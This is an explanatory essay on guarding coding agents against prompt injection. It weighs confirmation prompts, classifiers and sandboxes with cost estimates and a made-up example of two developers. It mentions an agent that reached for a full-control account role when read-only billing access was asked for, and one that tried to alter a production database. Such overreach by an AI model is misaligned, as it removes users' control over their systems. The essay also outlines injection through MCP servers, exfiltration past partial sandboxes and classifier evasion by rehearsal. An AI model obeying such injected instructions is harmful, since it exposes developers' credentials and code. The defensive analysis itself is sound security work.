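Two experiments, *HarnessSecurity-Bench* and the Trajectory Labs tests of Codex, avoid the problem because they tested agents against prompt injection with and without a reviewer. In both, about 3.3 times as many attacks succeeded without the reviewer. Both used models as reviewers, so there is still no comparable measurement for human reviewers.

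A targeted attack breaks the assumption altogether. If an attacker rehearses until one wording gets past the classifier, the catch rate for that attack is zero, whatever the average, and removing the classifier would change nothing. (It did make the attacker work harder, and it would still stop people who didn't bother to rehearse.)

An attack that takes several steps can give the reviewer more than one chance to stop it, but only at steps that look wrong. Two of the confirmation prompts in the GitHub demonstration would have looked odd. If the chances of refusing them were independent, someone with a 13.6% chance of refusing each would have a 25% chance of refusing at least one. They may not be independent, because a reviewer who has stopped reading the prompts would miss both.

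### Two developers with different amounts to lose

In an invented example, Mira works on the level editor of a free game, and Owen looks after a shop's payment system. Mira's agent runs in a sandbox that contains one copy of the project and no passwords, and its token only lets it propose changes, which a colleague reviews. Owen's agent runs in his own terminal with credentials that can change the live customer database. Suppose a successful attack costs Mira $500 in clean-up and Owen's company $500,000.

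Mira and Owen use a model on which 19% of attacks succeed, and with confirmation on, each catches 13.6% of bad commands. In a session that includes an attack, turning confirmation off adds an expected loss of about $13 for Mira (0.19 × 0.136 × $500) and about $13,000 for Owen.

Answering prompts also takes time. If Mira and Owen each answer 20 prompts in a session at 8 seconds each, the pace in Yan's study, they each spend under three minutes, worth perhaps $3. Mira's prompts are worth that cost only if nearly one session in four meets an attack, which is hard to believe. Owen's are worth it if about one session in 4,300 does. Attacks may or may not be that common, but he would be unwise to assume they are rarer.

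If Owen instead spent 30 seconds reading each prompt and caught 90% of attacks, the prompts would cost him about $12 a session and save about $85,000 in each session that encountered an attack. They would then break even if about one session in 7,000 encountered an attack. If he kept skimming but switched to a model that obeys 0.09% of attacks, one session in 20 would have to encounter an attack for the prompts to break even.

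The calculation leaves out mistakes that involve no attacker. Anthropic's internal log of such mistakes includes an agent's attempt to change the structure of a production database. Owen's confirmation prompts might catch these mistakes too, so he has a stronger reason to keep the prompts than the calculation alone would give him.

Mira's $500 figure holds only if somebody checks her agent's changes before players install them. If her token could publish releases, an attack on her would reach everyone who updates the editor, and her loss per success would be closer to Owen's. Stolen credentials can also cause damage long after the theft. When Wiz published its follow-up on Nx, almost 100 of the npm tokens leaked in the first phase (more than 40%) still worked, and a thief might use any of them to tamper with other packages.

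### Sandboxing as a substitute

The sandbox and the narrow token protect Mira better than any reviewer in the table could, because they cut her loss per successful attack by a factor of 1,000 in this example. A sandbox also doesn't need to detect an attack, because its limits hold even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox needs to restrict both files and the network. If it restricts only files, an injected agent can still send out any sensitive file it can read, such as the keys a developer uses to log in to servers. If it restricts only the network, the agent may regain network access by changing something outside the sandbox.

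The best figure for how well cutting off network access prevents attacks comes from *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, where attacks succeeded about 71 times as often with the network available as without it. Cutting off access also kept the agents from doing a good deal of legitimate work.

Sandboxes also reduce interruptions. Anthropic reported 84% fewer permission prompts in internal use, according to Inventive HQ, a secondary source. Cursor reports that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The companies may not have counted the same thing, and neither figure measures attacks. An 84% cut would reduce 50 prompts to 8, which would keep a developer in the early part of a session, where Anthropic's testers caught 17% instead of 5%, though 17% is still a poor catch rate.

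Claude Code's sandbox takes a little work to set up and more to maintain. On Linux, including Linux running inside Windows, it requires two extra packages, which most developers can install in a few minutes. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because somebody has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* describes the opposite approach, in which the company built a sandbox to avoid writing very detailed lists of permitted commands. The sandbox relies on a macOS feature that Chrome also uses. Cursor's agents most often ask to leave the sandbox to access the internet. Developers therefore see fewer prompts, but many of them concern internet access, which an attacker needs to take data out.

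Some sandboxes have large gaps. The one built into Claude Code covers only shell commands, according to Anthropic, while the agent's own file tools and any MCP servers run directly on the developer's machine. The attack in the GitHub demonstration worked entirely through an MCP server, so this sandbox would not have stopped it. Developers can close the gap by running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine, which takes more work. Even then, the agent can leak anything it can read if it has network access, and it can add a back door to the project if it has write access.

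Isolation can also fail at the edges, as it did when Cline's issue job shared a cache with the publishing job.

In the three supply-chain attacks, a sandbox setting would not have helped much because the attacker set the launch options. But if the entire development environment had been in a container with no valuable credentials, the Nx script would have found little to steal, with or without an agent.

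### Should a classifier and a sandbox replace the prompts?

The argument for replacing confirmation holds even if developers are diligent. Anthropic estimates that confirmation prompts require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Cursor adds that engineers now run several agents at once and have to switch between their questions. Few people could read all of these prompts properly. At the measured catch rates, confirmation stops between one in twenty and one in seven attacks, while interrupting developers throughout the day.

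Asking for approval may also make things worse, because tired users turn on bypass mode, as Gusto's engineers were starting to do, and lose even the small protection they had. A classifier doesn't get tired, and it can keep refusing an action that a person in a hurry would approve. Anthropic has designed its classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A developer who wants to do that has to leave the classifier mode or run the command herself, which is much harder to do by reflex than pressing a key to approve it.

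A classifier will still miss some attacks, as Anthropic says of any probabilistic defence. Anthropic favours limiting what an agent can damage over relying on supervision. The overall argument is that a classifier should handle routine decisions, a sandbox should limit the consequences, and most approval prompts should be removed.

Defenders of confirmation can accept nearly all of this and still object to measuring the average prompt. Most of the expected loss comes from a few actions, such as changing a live database or publishing a release, so Owen may need to read only two prompts well out of hundreds.

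The user also knows what he meant, which a classifier can only infer. The classifier's most common mistake was misjudging whether the user had consented, and the obvious remedy is to ask him. In one incident from Anthropic's announcement, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account. The classifier blocked it, but the user would have quickly seen the problem too if an approval prompt had named the role clearly.

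An attacker can test attacks on a copy of the classifier but not on Owen, and doesn't know what Owen would find strange in his own system. Anthropic still wants careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

Nobody has measured how well careful readers do, which weakens this defence, and Anthropic's testers did badly even when they were fresh. Developers might pay far more attention to a rare prompt about a production database than to the thirtieth request to run a test, but no published experiment has checked this with working developers on their own systems.

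A person can review those few actions without reviewing everything else, and she can do so after the classifier instead of in place of it. Suppose she refuses only half of the dangerous production changes that the classifier allows. If the model obeys 19% of attacks, the classifier catches 89% of the resulting dangerous actions, and Owen's $500,000 is at stake, her review reduces the expected loss by about $5,000 for each session that meets an attack. If she does no better than the testers, who refused about 5% of what the classifier had let through, the reduction is about $500.
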